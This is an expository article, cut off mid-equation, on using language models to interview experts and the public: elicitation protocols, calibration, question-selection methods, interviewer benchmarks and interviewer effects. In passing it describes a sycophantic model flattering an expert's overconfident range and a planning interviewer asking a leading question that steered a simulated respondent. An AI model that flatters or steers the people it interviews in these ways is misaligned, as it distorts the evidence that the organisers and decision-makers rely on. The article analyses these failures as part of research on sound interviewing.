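# Language Models as Interviewers in Expert Elicitation, Deliberative Polls and Preference Surveys

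## Structured expert elicitation and the interviewer's role

Structured expert elicitation is a planned interview that turns what specialists know about an uncertain quantity into a probability distribution. Regulators, companies and government departments use it when they have to make a decision before the data exist. People have traditionally run these interviews, but language models can now run them too. Organisers also use language models to moderate public discussions and to ask people about their preferences.

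One example of traditional expert elicitation concerns tisagenlecleucel, a leukaemia treatment that modifies a patient's own immune cells to attack the cancer. In May 2017, it had about a year and a half of published trial data in children and young adults whose leukaemia had returned or resisted other drugs. Whether it was worth its price depended on how many of these patients would be alive years later, which no dataset recorded. Statisticians can extend a survival curve past the end of a trial, but different curves can give very different predictions. *Structured expert elicitation for long-term survival outcomes in health technology assessment* describes this general difficulty in drug appraisal. In *Integrating expert opinion with clinical trial data to extrapolate long-term survival*, Cope, Ayers and colleagues (2019) therefore asked seven doctors to estimate long-term survival.

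Each doctor reviewed a dossier of evidence and did a practice exercise, then used a sliding bar on a web page to give the highest plausible, lowest plausible and most likely share of patients alive after two, three, four and five years. Before each value became final, the doctor had to answer challenges to it, such as whether they leaned towards figures above or below it. The doctors later met in an anonymous web chat, where a facilitator showed them everyone's estimates and two candidate curves, and they all preferred the same curve. With their estimates added, that curve put survival at 67.5% after two years and 54.9% after five. The trial later recorded 66% at two years. Novartis (2022), the manufacturer, reported 55% at five years, with a 95% confidence interval of 43% to 66%. HMP Global Learning Network's *Tisagenlecleucel Shows Durable Five-Year Remissions* summarises a July 2026 journal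 article that puts five-year survival at either 55% or 62.4%, depending on how the analysis treats patients who later had a transplant.

This is less impressive than it looks, because the same curve gave similar central figures without the doctors' estimates. The doctors helped pick the curve and narrow the range around it, but at five years the range still ran from 24.5% to 80.5%. Six of the seven had been too pessimistic about year two. (One of the study's authors worked for Novartis, although the doctors did not know who the sponsor was.) Two doctors also gave a lowest plausible figure of about 50% for year five, and Cope and colleagues doubt that they thought anything lower was impossible. More likely they had misunderstood the question. It is the interviewer's job to ask follow-up questions, and one more might have caught the misunderstanding.

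### Quantiles, calibration and seed questions

*Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (O'Hagan, 2019) defines elicitation as expressing what experts know about an uncertain quantity as a probability distribution. The respondent is the expert or member of the public who answers the questions. The facilitator is the person or system that runs the elicitation or guides a group's work.

Experts can't state a whole probability distribution, so facilitators usually ask for a few quantiles and fit a smooth curve to them. A quantile is a value that the unknown quantity has a stated probability of falling below. If an expert's 5% quantile for five-year survival is 30% and the 95% quantile is 80%, the expert believes there is a 90% chance that the true figure is between 30% and 80%. The quartiles are the 25%, 50% (median) and 75% quantiles.

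Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. To measure it the organisers need seed questions, whose answers they know (or soon will) and the expert does not. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, work through the arithmetic for an expert who gives 90% ranges on ten such questions. A well-calibrated expert should expect about one true value to fall outside. Suppose three do. If the ranges really were 90% ranges and the questions were independent, the chance of three or more misses would be

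$$P(X \ge 3) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{2} \binom{10}{k}\, 0.1^{k}\, 0.9^{10-k} \approx 0.07$$

which is unlucky but not damning. For four or more misses the chance drops to 0.01, and for five or more to 0.002. Colson and Cooke use a probability of this kind as the expert's score for statistical accuracy, their preferred name for calibration.

Experts do rather badly on calibration. In 33 studies from 2006 to March 2015, only 87 of 320 experts scored above 0.05, though all of them were established in their fields. Judging how well one knows a subject seems to be a fairly separate skill from knowing it.

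An expert can earn a good calibration score by giving ranges so wide that they are useless. A range of 3% to 90% for the share of a population exposed to some hazard, for example, will rarely be wrong. Colson and Cooke therefore also score informativeness, which rewards narrow ranges. The seed questions also have to resemble the real ones. Experts are no better than anyone else at questions like the population of Venice, and their scores on such questions do not predict how they will perform in their own field. Better seed questions come from reports that are about to appear or from unusual breakdowns of existing data.

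### What the facilitator does in five protocols

A protocol fixes in advance how the interview will go and how the organisers will turn several experts' answers into one distribution. Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, compare five that health researchers use. Most of them end in a weighted average, the linear pool

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, f_i(x), \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i = 1$$

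where $f_i$ is the distribution from expert $i$ and $w_i$ is the weight that expert receives. The exception is SHELF.

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) requires the most from its facilitator, who first takes private estimates from each expert, then reveals them all and leads a discussion of why they differ. O'Hagan advises facilitators to draw out the quiet experts, limit the talkative ones, stop people repeating themselves, and write up points of agreement where the group can correct them. The facilitator then asks what a "rational impartial observer" would believe after hearing the whole discussion, and the group agrees on that observer's distribution. O'Hagan has never known a group fail to agree, but Soares and colleagues warn that seeking consensus can make the final distribution artificially narrow. The main protection against this is a facilitator willing to challenge the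 group.

O'Hagan gives an awkward example from a workshop he ran in 2014 on the future rate of long-term illness among people over 85 in the UK. The group gave a 20% chance that the rate would rise by more than 4%, although only one of its five members had privately put the chance below 25%. O'Hagan questioned the figure, and the experts had reasons for keeping it, but the written record omits this exchange, so a reader cannot tell whether the group had learned something from the discussion or had only become more confident.

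Cooke's classical method shifts most of that responsibility onto a scoring rule. The facilitator collects quantiles, typically 5%, 50% and 95%, for the real questions and for a set of seed questions, and the experts need not talk to one another. Each expert's weight is proportional to statistical accuracy multiplied by informativeness, and experts whose accuracy falls below a cutoff get zero weight. In a study of invasive species in the Great Lakes that Colson and Cooke recount, nine experts answered thirteen seed questions, and their accuracy scores ranged from about one in a billion to 0.45. Two of the nine received all the weight. The weighted combination scored 0.928 for accuracy, against 0.044 for a plain average, and its ranges were narrower. Some of that advantage is expected because the weights were chosen using the same thirteen questions.

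IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Experts give private estimates, the facilitator displays them without names and leads a discussion, and then everyone estimates again in private. The organisers average the second set, either equally or with weights based on answers to seed questions. According to *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, experts give a lower bound, an upper bound and a best estimate, and do not have to agree. The protocol can also be run remotely. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) had 76 participants in eight groups estimate fourteen future events on the Great Barrier Reef, then scored the estimates once the outcomes were known.

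In the **Delphi method**, the facilitator is more like an editor than an interviewer. Experts answer separately over several rounds, and between rounds the facilitator sends them an anonymous summary of the panel's answers, which is their only contact with each other. Classic Delphi continues until the panel reaches a chosen level of agreement, which has ranged from 51% to 80% across studies. The European Food Safety Authority's version asks for probability distributions, runs a fixed number of rounds and pools the results. The agency's first attempt failed, and an interviewer would have noticed the problem within the first few questions. The agency had emailed the experts detailed instructions, and O'Hagan reports that their answers showed they had either not read them or not fully understood them.

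*Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* (Bojke, Soares and colleagues, 2021) sets out the **Medical Research Council reference protocol** for health technology assessment (decisions such as whether a health system should pay for a treatment). A facilitator trains and questions at least five experts one at a time, preferably face to face, and their probability distributions are pooled with equal weights. The protocol doesn't rely on consensus, partly because deadlines are short and busy specialists are hard to gather in one room. Its designers also drew on an experiment in which people who revised their estimates after seeing a group summary were no more or less accurate than people who left theirs unchanged.

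O'Hagan thinks the evidence is not enough to show which protocol is best, because a fair test would need large numbers of genuine experts, randomly allocated to protocols, answering questions whose answers can later be checked. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, knew of no well-powered comparison either, nor of any study of how facilitators influence the group dynamics in an elicitation. Everyone in the field expects an experienced facilitator to do better, and the protocols are designed on that assumption, but as of 2021 nobody had measured by how much. There is therefore no firm human baseline for comparing a machine with a good human facilitator.

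### How an interviewer can change an answer

The facilitator chooses questions, probes, asks for numbers, responds to what the respondent says and, in groups, summarises. A probe is a follow-up question that asks for more detail, a reason or a clarification. Each of these tasks can improve the information but can also influence the answer.

An anchor is a number that respondents encounter before making an estimate and that pulls the estimate towards it. O'Hagan demonstrated this on people attending his training courses. He asked for the probability that the 2011 census had counted more than 8 million Muslims in England and Wales, and the probability that it had counted more than 2 million. He randomised which question came first, and about 90 people answered each version. Those asked about 8 million first gave higher average probabilities to both questions, and the pattern held across the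 ten courses apart from one reversal. The attendees were not a random sample, but because he randomised the order within each course, the result is hard to explain away. This is why SHELF does not let the facilitator propose values while experts are making their private estimates. An interviewer that suggests a figure such as 40%, even as an illustration, pulls the expert's estimate towards it.

Framing is a choice of wording or emphasis that changes answers without changing the facts asked about. For example, "ninety per cent survive" and "ten per cent die" describe the same trial result. A leading question, such as "You'd agree that the effect will last, wouldn't you?", also suggests which answer the interviewer expects.

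Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the person it is talking to. In an elicitation, a sycophantic model might compliment an expert on an overconfident range instead of challenging it.

Steering is any systematic shift in answers that the interviewer causes, whether or not anyone intended it. Good facilitators steer constantly by this definition. For example, SHELF has them ask experts to imagine that the true value turned out to be just outside their range, so that overconfident experts will widen it. To judge whether a shift means the interview went wrong, one must also ask whether it moved the answer closer to the correct one, which depends on what "correct" means for the question.

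### Three settings and what counts as correct

In expert elicitation, the quantity being estimated has a true value. Five-year survival, for example, is a definite percentage, and after five years anyone can compare the estimate with it. That comparison may come too late to help the decision, and for some quantities it is never possible, which is why seed questions matter so much. Even so, an interviewer whose experts are better calibrated than another's, with ranges no wider, has clearly done better.

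Colson and Cooke distinguish whether a stated judgement matches reality from whether it matches what the expert believes. They cite the observation that the match with belief cannot be measured, because elicitation is the only access anyone has to the belief. Researchers working with experts can mostly ignore this and look at outcomes, but it is the main problem in deliberative polls and preference surveys.

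A deliberative poll surveys a random sample of the public, gives the participants balanced briefing material, puts them into small discussion groups led by a moderator and then surveys them again. The aim is to measure considered opinion, meaning what people think about an issue such as a pension reform once they have heard the arguments and had time to weigh them. No later event can prove the final answers wrong. A change between the two surveys is not a sign of bad moderation either, since the method exists to let people change their minds. To examine how a change came about, organisers can still check whether each side got a hearing and whether groups with different moderators moved in different directions.

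A preference survey asks people what they want or would choose. Sometimes they already have an answer. Most people know, for example, whether they would rather live in a city. But someone asked how much extra tax they would pay for a cleaner river may have to work it out on the spot, from whatever the conversation has brought to mind. If they had no settled preference beforehand, there is none for the interviewer to report accurately, and the interview helps create the preference it measures. Weaker tests are still possible, such as whether the person gives the same answer to a different wording a week later, or recognises the interviewer's summary as their own view.

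Hanea and colleagues distinguish matters of fact from matters of value and confine themselves to facts, which is sensible for their purposes. But the seed question, the best tool for catching a bad expert interview, has no counterpart when people are saying what they value. Organisers can only compare answers instead. If they randomly assign respondents to different interviewers or wordings, a difference in the average answers shows that at least one interviewer or wording steered respondents, but not which answer was right. A team of human interviewers already provides some of this comparison, because their results vary from one interviewer to another, which survey researchers call interviewer variance. When a single model questions everyone, there is no such variation to examine.

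### Why organisers want to automate the interview

Structured expert elicitation takes a lot of time and labour. At O'Hagan's 2014 workshop, five experts spent a day producing three distributions. Training, practice and a review of the evidence took the whole morning, and the elicitation of the main quantity began at 2:15 p.m. The IDEA protocol covers more questions, but Hanea and colleagues pass on advice that twenty a day is a reasonable load. Interviewing experts separately is still labour-intensive. In *A Method for Estimating Resource Use and Costs*, an elicitation about melanoma treatment, one researcher led each expert through the questions by video call.

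SHELF also depends on an experienced facilitator. Soares and colleagues suggest simpler protocols with less interaction for organisations with little elicitation expertise, but many organisations seem to use no protocol at all. Soares and colleagues describe a review of 25 company submissions to NICE, the body that advises on which treatments the health service in England should fund. Twenty-three used expert judgement, which informed 173 parameters, but only four gave specifics of the method, such as a questionnaire or a transcript. The realistic alternative to an automated interview is therefore often an unrecorded, informal chat with an adviser, rather than a day with someone like O'Hagan. A language model that asked every expert the planned questions and kept the transcript might improve on that even if it were not an especially good facilitator.

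Language models can interview many people at once, which is most useful outside expert elicitation. A deliberative poll with hundreds of participants needs a moderator for every small group. Researchers surveying thousands of people can rarely afford interviewers to ask follow-up questions, so they use a fixed questionnaire.

Automating the facilitator does not relieve the shortage of experts. The seven doctors still have to turn up, and their time may be scarcer than the facilitator's. That shortage has prompted a different use of language models, as simulated experts that give the estimates human experts would otherwise give. This is easy to confuse with interviewing, in which the model puts questions to people, because the literature calls both "elicitation".

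Most papers on "LLM elicitation" are about simulated experts. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) uses models as panelists in a Delphi study. *Exploiting LLMs for Automatic Hypothesis Assessment via a Logit-Based Calibrated Prior* (2025) calls SHELF costly and time-consuming, and derives distributions for correlations from a model's internal scores without interviewing anyone. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) describes its models as elicitation "assistants", but they supply the numbers themselves instead of interviewing experts. Their intervals were badly overconfident. Larger models were more accurate, but extra reasoning effort did not consistently improve results.

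Findings like these are very limited evidence of how well a model would interview experts. A model with very poor estimates could still ask a cardiologist clear questions in a sensible order, and even excellent estimates could ruin an interview if the model hinted at them. The same system can also both interview experts and produce estimates. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report on estimating the dangers of AI, considers using simulated experts to supplement or replace human ones, on the grounds that people who know both a risk domain and AI development are very rare. It also raises the possibility that experts contribute their knowledge in ordinary language and the model works it into the estimate. The final probability would then be the model's, so a seed question would test the model's calibration along with the expert's.

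## How a language-model interviewer chooses its questions

An interviewer takes the lead and works for someone other than the person answering, whereas a chat assistant waits for a request and tries to satisfy it. De Lima and Yang (2026), in *YIELD*, call a system that interviews people an information elicitation agent. It gathers facts for an institution such as a court, a newspaper or a research team, and it succeeds if the answers are useful to that institution, whether or not the respondent benefits. An interview has many reasonable next questions at any moment, and usually nobody can say afterwards which would have been best, whereas a request for a train time has a right answer.

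Most language-model interviewers are ordinary assistants instructed to behave differently, and they still behave partly like assistants. De Lima and Yang collected 2,281 transcripts of people questioning other people, including oral histories, academic interviews and court proceedings, with an average of 171 turns each. They then gave small models five turns of a conversation and asked them to write the interviewer's next turn. In the academic interviews, the real interviewers averaged 17 tokens per turn (a token is a word or part of one). Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model from Meta, averaged about 40 with only written instructions on how to interview, and 11 or 12 after training on the transcripts. Without that training, it also stayed longer on topics the conversation had already covered.

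Crowd workers still preferred the wordy questions. They rated them 4.25 out of 5 for moving the conversation forward, compared with 3.89 for the questions the human interviewers had asked. The workers saw only a short excerpt and no reply, so they couldn't see how a long question affects the answer. Developers who tune an interviewer on ratings like these will probably get longer questions. However, the models had at most 8 billion parameters, and current large models may behave better.

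### One turn of an interview

Before each question, the model receives its instructions, a topic guide and the transcript so far as one long text. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) prints the instructions for an interview about migration. The model must use the questionnaire "as a guide, not as a rigid script" and follow up whatever the respondent brings up before returning to the questionnaire, but it must also cover every question by the end. These demands conflict whenever a respondent is talkative, and the instructions call for a balance without specifying how to reach it.

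The topic guide lists what the organisers want to learn. In *AInterviewer* (2026), it consists of thematic sections, each with main questions, possible probes and some context. The designer can fix the exact wording and order. After each answer, the system chooses whether to probe further or move on to the next item in the guide.

Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI interview?*, split this work among three agents, all copies of one model with different instructions. A classification agent makes yes-or-no decisions, such as whether the respondent has already answered the next main question. A reformulation agent rewords that question to fit what the respondent said earlier, and a probing agent writes the follow-ups. The researchers wrote the main questions themselves so that they could justify each one, and let the model improvise only the probes. They set the classification agent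 to always give its most likely answer but allowed some randomness in the other two agents, so two respondents who type the same answer can get different follow-up questions.

Anugraha, Padmakumar and Yang (2026), in *SparkMe*, turn the vague "balance" into a formula. The value of an interview is

$$U = \alpha C - \beta L + \gamma E$$

where $C$ is how much of the topic guide the answers cover, $L$ is the cost of the interview's length, and $E$ is how much it covers of relevant subtopics that the guide did not foresee. The organisers choose the weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$. In the tests, an unforeseen subtopic counted twice as much as a planned one, and three times as much as the cost of an extra question.

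An agenda agent files notes on each answer under the relevant subtopic and judges whether the respondent has covered that subtopic in enough detail. The interviewing agent reads the agenda, then asks for more detail, follows up on something new, or moves on. Every two turns, a planning agent simulates three ways the conversation could continue, including the respondent's answers, and recommends the direction with the highest expected value. The planning agent uses the simulated answers only to compare directions, and the interviewing agent responds to what the respondent actually says.

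Planning can, however, lead to leading questions. In one test, a simulated lawyer described how an AI error had once exposed a blind spot in their research. One hypothetical question in the plan was whether the lawyer ever invited such errors on purpose. The interviewer then asked how they intentionally design their work to get more of these moments, which presupposes that they do, and the lawyer described a deliberate method. Anugraha and colleagues checked for leading questions in their study with human respondents and found very few, so this example may be unusual.

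### Knowing when to stop

The simplest stopping rule is a fixed number of questions. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026), the model asks about ten preset areas of life, reads the answers, asks three to five follow-ups and then stops. Of the eight earlier systems that Anugraha and colleagues compare with their own, three stop at the end of a script and five continue until the respondent chooses to stop. The most patient people contribute the most material under that last rule, and they may not be typical.

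SparkMe stops when no items are left on its agenda. With simulated respondents, it covered 98% of a 48-item guide within 38 turns. MimiTalk, the strongest competing system, has no stopping rule. It covered 90% with a limit of 72 turns and often repeated questions once it had run out of new ones. But a rule like SparkMe's depends on the agenda agent's judgement. If that agent marks a subtopic as complete after a fluent but shallow answer, the interviewer will move on.

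### Interviewing by voice

A voice interviewer usually adds speech recognition before the language model and speech synthesis after it, the three components described in *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (Tirumala, Jain and colleagues, 2025). The best recognition systems get about 5% of English words wrong on recordings but about 10.9% in live conversation. Errors are especially likely to matter in interviews that collect numbers, since "fifteen" and "fifty" sound alike and either may be a plausible estimate. Transcription also discards tone of voice, so the language model can't detect that an expert sounded doubtful.

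The system must also detect when the respondent has finished answering. The interviewer in *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) treats more than four seconds of silence as the end of an answer. That threshold is reasonable for someone telling a story, but an expert working out a 5% quantile could easily pause for longer.

Newer models that take in and produce speech directly, without the separate stages, are now fast enough for live interviews, though Tirumala and colleagues considered them too slow in 2025. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (2026) measured how long callers waited for a reply. The median was 2.4 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-Live, a direct speech model, against 2.6 and 3.1 seconds for two staged systems, and the gap between GPT-Live and the faster staged system could be chance. Looking something up with an outside tool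 added about a second in all three. Delays like these limit how much planning a system can do between an answer and the next question, which is one reason SparkMe's planner runs in the background.

### Tracking a belief about the respondent

The systems described so far store information about the respondent as notes and transcripts. In theory, an interviewer could instead assign a probability to every possible state of the respondent's mind and update these probabilities after each answer. De Lima and Yang reject this as infeasible because the possible states would have to cover everything the person might know, think or believe. The approach becomes manageable if the organisers choose in advance a few things to find out.

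Stuart, Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *Beyond the Resumé*, do this for job interviews. Their rubric lists several dimensions, such as autonomy, and describes low, medium and high levels of each. One copy of GPT-5, the judge, reads the applicant's CV and gives a probability for each level. After every answer it revises the probabilities and writes down why. A separate copy asks the questions. The size of the update after answer $t$ is

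$$\Delta_t = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\mathrm{TV}(B_{t,d},\,B_{t-1,d}), \qquad \mathrm{TV}(p,q)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{\ell}|p(\ell)-q(\ell)|$$

where $D$ is the number of dimensions and $B_{t,d}$ holds the probabilities for dimension $d$ after that answer. TV stands for total variation distance, the amount of probability that has moved from some levels to others.

Suppose an interviewer is asking a doctor about survival after the leukaemia treatment tisagenlecleucel, and considers just two hypotheses about the doctor's view: relapses will mostly stop after two years, or they will continue. It starts at 50/50. It then asks a question whose answer points to the correct hypothesis 80% of the time. By Bayes' rule the favoured hypothesis now has probability

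$$\frac{0.5\times0.8}{0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.2}=0.8$$

and the total variation is $\frac{1}{2}(0.3+0.3)=0.3$. If the answer were right only 60% of the time, the belief would move to 60/40, a total variation of 0.1.

The interviewer can also measure uncertainty in bits, using the entropy $H=-\sum p\log_2 p$. A 50/50 belief has 1 bit of uncertainty, an 80/20 belief has 0.72 and a 60/40 belief has 0.97. The better question gains about 0.28 bits and the worse one about 0.03. The interviewer would need at least ten of the worse questions to learn as much as from the better one, although the better question scores only three times as high by total variation.

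Stuart and colleagues ran 180 interviews with simulated applicants, each playing one of six profiles. The judge's final probabilities identified the correct profile 76.1% of the time, compared with 16.7% from the CV alone, which is the same as guessing. The average update to those probabilities also fell, from 0.062 after the first answer to 0.021 after the twelfth, but this is weaker evidence that the judge was learning, because updates also shrink when the questions become repetitive. A version of the judge that couldn't see its own previous probabilities shifted them noticeably in 98% of tests where the new answer was irrelevant, compared with 2% for the version used in the study.

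Showing the judge's current beliefs to the interviewer made little difference to the interviews, so Stuart and colleagues left them out of the main test. In this system, total variation measures how much the answers changed the judge's belief, and the interviewer doesn't use it to choose questions. It would also be a risky target, because a belief that goes from 50/50 to 80/20 and back accumulates 0.6 of total variation with no net change.

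### Choosing the most informative question

To choose by information, a system has to estimate the gain before it asks. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, use the expected information gain of a question $x$:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(x)=H[p(y\mid x)]-\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H[p(y\mid\theta,x)]\big]$$

Here $y$ is the answer and $\theta$ is the hypothesis. The formula takes the system's uncertainty about the answer and subtracts the uncertainty that would remain if it knew which hypothesis was true. In the doctor example, both answers are equally likely beforehand, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. Knowing the doctor's view would still leave 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the answer, so the difference is again 0.28 bits.

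The subtraction matters because some answers are unpredictable without being informative. Choudhury and colleagues illustrate this with the game 20 Questions, where the player tries to identify a celebrity. "Is this person European?" scores 0.80, because it splits the candidates well and has a clear answer for nearly all of them. Asking whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal scores only 0.01, because the answer is almost as uncertain but knowing who the person was would hardly help to predict it.

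The system lists possible hypotheses, writes several multiple-choice questions, and predicts the answer to each one under each hypothesis. It uses these predictions to score the questions and asks the one with the highest score. With this method GPT-4o identified 93 of 100 animals, compared with 45 when it was only told to ask informative questions. When GPT-4o chose from candidate questions by its own judgement, it identified 70. The improvement was smaller for film preferences, which are much vaguer than animals. Another language model gave all the answers in these tests. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models may need less help.

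This method can mislead when the list of hypotheses omits what the expert cares about. If the doctor's real concern is how many patients will go on to have a transplant, an interviewer that considers only the two relapse hypotheses would predict the same answer about transplants under both. The expected gain from asking about transplants is therefore zero, and it never asks. It interprets every reply as evidence about relapse and may end up very confident in one of the two hypotheses. Even if no single question was misleading, a reader of the transcript would conclude that the doctor's concern was relapse.

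Choudhury and colleagues found that models produce narrow lists of hypotheses, with too much confidence in a few, and that GPT-4o often suggested hypotheses that contradicted earlier answers. At each turn, their system therefore asks for varied hypotheses, deletes those that conflict with the answers so far and gives the rest equal weight. Without these precautions, GPT-4o's score on animals fell from 93 to 25. The precautions work well when the model can generate the right hypothesis, as GPT-4o certainly can for every animal in the game. But organisers interview experts because experts know things that aren't written down, and resampling won't add a hypothesis that the model can't generate.

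SparkMe looks for new subjects in the respondent's own answers instead. In a study of 70 workers' use of AI, SparkMe interviewed half and MimiTalk the other half. Only SparkMe's interviews produced unforeseen material, which people in the same professions rated 4.14 out of 5 for relevance. Five research specialists also rated SparkMe's probing higher, at 3.85 against 2.70. They gave it a lower score for letting participants keep control of their own accounts (3.75 against 4.20), but that difference could easily be due to chance. SparkMe accepts a new subtopic only if it falls within one of the guide's existing topics, so the organisers' choice of topics still limits what it can explore.

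*AI Conversational Interviewing* uses a simpler safeguard. Its interview ends with an open-ended question about whether the respondent would like to share anything else about migration, which a system that scores only multiple-choice questions would never ask.

### Tests on software requirements

Someone who commissions a website typically leaves out much of what they want, and a good interviewer finds out what is missing. *ReqElicitGym* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests this skill on 101 website projects. The interviewer sees a short request and has up to 20 turns to uncover an average of about six unstated requirements. A language model plays the client and reveals a requirement only in response to a relevant question. The table gives the share of unstated requirements that each model uncovered.

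| Model | Without step-by-step reasoning | With step-by-step reasoning | Average turns without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 11.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 5.8 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 3.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.13 | 0.14 | 4.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.11 | 0.10 | 7.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 6.4 |

Even DeepSeek V3.2 found only about two requirements in six. GPT-5.2 used nearly every turn and still found very little, while GLM-4.7 and Qwen3 stopped after about four turns. Reasoning step by step made individual questions more productive, but it also shortened the interview for most models, so they didn't reliably find more. The models seldom asked the client to clarify an earlier statement, and it rarely helped when they did. They almost never uncovered requirements about visual style, where no model scored above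 0.01.

All seven models date from 2025 or January 2026 and are now old, but newer scores for models of the same generation suggest that most of the problem was the lack of a plan. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *From Chat to Interview*, built OntoAgent, which separates what to ask from how to ask it. It first reads other website descriptions and organises the details they mention into a tree. For example, "interaction" might have a branch for search, which might include an item for sorting rules. During the interview, OntoAgent ranks the items by relevance, picks one, and has the language model word the question. If the client rejects a whole feature, such as logging in, it drops the related items. After several fruitless questions in one area, it asks whether anything there remains to discuss. It stops when no items are left or it reaches 20 turns.

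With GPT-5.1, OntoAgent uncovered 69% of the unstated requirements. Better instructions alone uncovered between 38% and 52%, and the paper gives 13% for the model with neither OntoAgent nor better instructions. (That baseline matches GPT-5.2's in the earlier test, both overall and for each type of requirement, so it may not come from GPT-5.1.) Adding just the tree raised the score to 41%, and adding ranking and pruning raised it to 69%. Six of the other models scored between 55% and 68% with OntoAgent, including Claude Opus 4.5, which rose from 8% to 63%. In a trial, six people playing clients rated OntoAgent's effectiveness at 5.87 out of 7, against 5.11 for the best alternative.

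The test suits OntoAgent rather well, however. The top level of its tree is interaction, content and style, the same three categories the benchmark uses to classify the hidden requirements. It also learned from descriptions of other projects in the same collection as the test projects. There are plenty of earlier examples for ordinary websites, but an interviewer asking about a new leukaemia treatment has few to learn from.

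The simulated clients also have a fixed list of wants and are told to say they don't care about anything else. An interviewer therefore gets no credit for discovering a want the test's designers hadn't thought of, and it can't do any harm by suggesting things. Many of OntoAgent's questions take the form "Do you need a login?", and a real client who hadn't considered a login might decide on the spot that they need one.

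## Interviewer effects when one model interviews everyone

People's answers depend partly on who is asking. In 1929 the American sociologist Stuart Rice noticed that interviewers were interpreting homeless men's situation through their own frameworks (Beullens and Loosveldt, 2016, *Interviewer Effects in the European Social Survey*). In 1947 Herbert Hyman began a research programme on interviewer effects at the National Opinion Research Center (NORC) in Chicago. He opened the resulting volume, *Isolation, Measurement, and Control of Interviewer Effect* (NORC, 1953), by calling it a "dangerous confession", because critics might treat its long list of errors as a reason to give up on interviews.

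Hyman also asked why survey researchers had measured these errors when anthropologists and psychiatrists, who depend on interviews just as much, rarely had. His explanation, which draws on the sociologist Robert Merton, was that anthropologists and psychiatrists usually work alone. Robert Redfield had described the Mexican village of Tepoztlán as contented and well integrated, but Oscar Lewis later reported fear, envy and distrust there. Some of the difference may be real change, but readers who had only Redfield's account had little reason to doubt it. A survey organisation sends out many interviewers with the same questions, so differences between their results show up in the data. When one language model interviews everyone, the organisers may have thousands of respondents but, like Redfield, they have no other interviewer's results to compare.

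### Which answers depend on the interviewer

According to Kim, Krosnick and Lelkes, in *Race of Interviewer Effects in Telephone Surveys*, more than 100 studies have examined the effects of the interviewer's race. Black interviewers tend to get more racially tolerant answers than white interviewers do. Black respondents name more Black actors among their favourites when the interviewer is Black. In Gallup's pooled telephone surveys from 2001 to 2004, both Black and white respondents gave more hopeful answers about the future of race relations in the United States when they thought the interviewer was of the other race. Gallup found little or no such effect for the large majority of its questions.

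Kim and colleagues describe two ways the group an interviewer belongs to can affect answers. Respondents may politely avoid saying anything that sounds like disapproval of that group. Or they may have no ready answer and, without hiding anything, build one from whatever comes to mind, which the interviewer's presence affects.

Interviewers can also affect results by influencing who takes part, even if every respondent answers honestly. Kim and colleagues tested for this effect in 36 telephone polls from the 2008 US presidential campaign. Black interviewers recorded more support for Barack Obama than white interviewers did because the two groups had persuaded different people to take part, with Black respondents making up a larger share of the Black interviewers' samples. A language-model interviewer could distort a survey in the same way if the people who refuse to talk to a machine differ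 from those who agree.

An interviewer's gender and age can also affect answers. The Inter-American Development Bank reports in *How Can Interviewer Characteristics Skew Survey Responses?* (2025) that people are more likely to endorse traditional or discriminatory views about gender when a man interviews them. *The effect of interviewer-respondent age difference on the reporting of sexual activity* covers 21 countries, and in most of them people were less likely to report ever having had sex if the interviewer was ten or more years older.

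Some of the largest effects come from a trial in Zambia that randomly assigned 16 interviewers to 965 female sex workers in three towns (Harling, Chanda and colleagues, 2019, *The influence of interviewers on survey responses among female sex workers*). The interviewers accounted for about 4% of the variance in the women's stated ages but 37% of the variance in a depression score. Among women who reported physical abuse in the past year, an estimated 37% of those interviewed by a man said a client was responsible, compared with 79% of those interviewed by a woman. For sexual abuse, the figures were 42% and 84%. The survey can't show which figures are closer to the truth.

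*Interviewer effects on abortion reporting* lists complex, sensitive, non-factual, open-ended and emotional questions as those most at risk of interviewer effects. Many of the questions organisers want language models to ask fall into these categories. Estimating a 5% quantile is complex, questions about preferences are non-factual, and the main attraction of a conversational interviewer is that it can handle open-ended answers.

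### Bias, variance and the design effect

An interviewer can push answers in a direction that all interviewers share, or in a direction of their own. Let $y_{ij}$ be the answer that respondent $i$ gives to interviewer $j$:

$$y_{ij} = \mu + b + u_j + e_{ij}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average answer free of any interviewer's influence, though for preferences it is doubtful that such an average exists. The term $b$ is the influence all interviewers share, $u_j$ is how far interviewer $j$ departs from the others, and $e_{ij}$ covers the differences between respondents. If people understate their drinking to anybody who asks, the understatement is part of $b$. If one interviewer sounds disapproving and gets lower figures than their colleagues, the difference is part of $u_j$.

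The shared part, $b$, is bias, and hiring more interviewers does not reduce it. The individual parts, $u_j$, produce interviewer variance, but they mostly cancel out in a large team because some interviewers push answers up and others push them down.

Suppose $k$ interviewers do $m$ interviews each, so that there are $n = km$ answers. If $\sigma_u^2$ is the variance of the $u_j$ and $\sigma_e^2$ the variance of the $e_{ij}$, the variance of the survey's average is

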